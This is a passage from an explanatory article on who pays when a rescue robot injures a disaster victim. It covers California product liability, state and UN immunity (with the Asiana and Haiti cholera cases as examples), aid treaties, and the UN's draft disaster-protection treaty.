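In California, the fire service would probably escape liability unless it had been grossly negligent. The family would have a better chance against the manufacturer. Once a victim shows that a product's design caused an injury, California law may require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

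A similar death led to a real lawsuit, though no robot was involved. After an Asiana Airlines plane crashed in San Francisco in July 2013, firefighters saw 16-year-old Ye Mengyuan on the ground and assumed she was dead. Fire vehicles then ran over her, and the coroner concluded that she was alive when they hit her. Her parents sued the city but dropped the case in 2015.

No well-known court judgment deals with harm by a rescue robot. Families may have settled claims privately, so the lack of judgments is weak evidence about how often such harm happens. Academic work doesn't fill the gap. *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) found six papers on the ethics of rescue robots, only one of which examined actual deployments. The outcomes suggested in this section therefore rest on cases about people, and the first court to hear a robot case could decide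 differently.

### Robots from another country

If a foreign government's rescue team had brought the crawler, the family might struggle to find a court that could hear the claim, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. Many countries make an exception for injuries that a foreign state's staff cause on their territory, but its scope varies. The EU's product rules might not apply either, because a public team that brings its own robot for a week hasn't sold it in the EU or used it commercially. Sales of the same model in the EU wouldn't help the family, since the rules apply to each individual robot.

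Some agreements settle in advance who handles claims. Under a 1986 treaty on help after nuclear accidents, the country that asked for help normally handles claims from injured people and may not sue the helpers, except over wilful misconduct. Countries can opt out of this rule. Within the United States, the Emergency Management Assistance Compact treats rescuers from another state as agents of the requesting state for liability purposes. These arrangements encourage countries and states to send help, and they let victims take claims to their own authorities. They don't guarantee payment, because those authorities may themselves be immune.

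The United Nations has much stronger protection, because under a 1946 convention nobody can sue it in a national court unless it waives its immunity. That immunity covers the World Food Programme, which has worked on remote driving for its amphibious trucks. The convention also requires the UN to provide some other way of settling private claims, but victims can't easily enforce that duty.

One example is the cholera epidemic in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. UN peacekeepers introduced the disease, which killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 a US appeals court ruled that it remained immune even if it had failed to offer them another way to settle their claims. The UN apologised later that year and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and support those affected, but governments contributed only a small part of the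 money.

For peacekeeping missions, the UN General Assembly has generally limited compensation for an injury or death to $50,000. A family with a claim involving a UN robot might therefore prefer to sue the robot's manufacturer, which doesn't share the UN's immunity.

Governments are also working on a general treaty to protect people in disasters. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided that they should conclude one by the end of 2027, based on draft articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2016. Under the draft, a country must seek outside help if a disaster clearly exceeds its ability to respond. Foreign teams need the country's consent, which it may not refuse arbitrarily. The country must also make it easier to bring in relief equipment. The draft's definition of equipment lists machines alongside search dogs and vehicles, so it is broad enough to include robots.

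The draft articles don't specify who should compensate people injured by a relief team. They ask countries to give foreign relief workers privileges and immunities, which could leave victims with fewer people to sue. Negotiators could balance this by borrowing the rule from the nuclear accident treaty, so that the country that asked for the robot would handle the family's claim.
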